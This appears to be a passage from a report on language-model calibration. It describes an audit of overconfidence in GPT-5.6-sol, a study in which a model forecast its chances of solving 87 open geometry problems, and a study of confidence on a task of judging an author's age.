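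GPT-5.6-sol's gap between confidence and accuracy was about 16 points overall, but it varied widely between questions. Sánchez classified the questions by how many linked facts a model had to look up. In the first condition, GPT-5.6-sol was right every time when there were two and 66.7% of the time when there were five. All its confidences were at least 90%, so it was overconfident by at least 23 points on the longest questions and not at all on the shortest. On a separate quiz about reading charts, its average confidence was 97.9% and it was right 97.1% of the time, so testing it only on charts would have made it look well calibrated.

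Grading errors probably make the models look more overconfident than they are. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", and two of the 41 questions were defective. One misgraded question adds 2.4 points to a model's gap if it affects all three attempts. Across the six models in the second condition, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but that share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading. Sánchez concludes that confident wrong answers are common under every scoring tried, but that their exact share is uncertain.

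### Forecasting success on open problems

A model can also state a probability before it attempts a task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. The model then attempted the problems over about three weeks. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained.

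| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

The model solved nine of the 87 open problems, with proofs or counterexamples checked in the proof language Lean. Its forecasts averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but its success rate was 0.103. This gap is much larger than the one in Sánchez's audit. The instructions may have widened it by requiring the model to find 100 problems with forecasts of at least 0.50, even if it would otherwise have given few problems a forecast that high.

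The forecasts were still useful for choosing problems. When a solved problem was paired with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That estimate is based on only nine successes, some of which used the same argument. If the pattern holds, recalibration could lower the probabilities while keeping their order.

When a model's stated confidence is unrelated to correctness, the best a recalibrator can do is give every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a narrow task, judging an author's age. For five of them, answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be correct, or were less likely to be. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so the number mainly indicated which model had answered.
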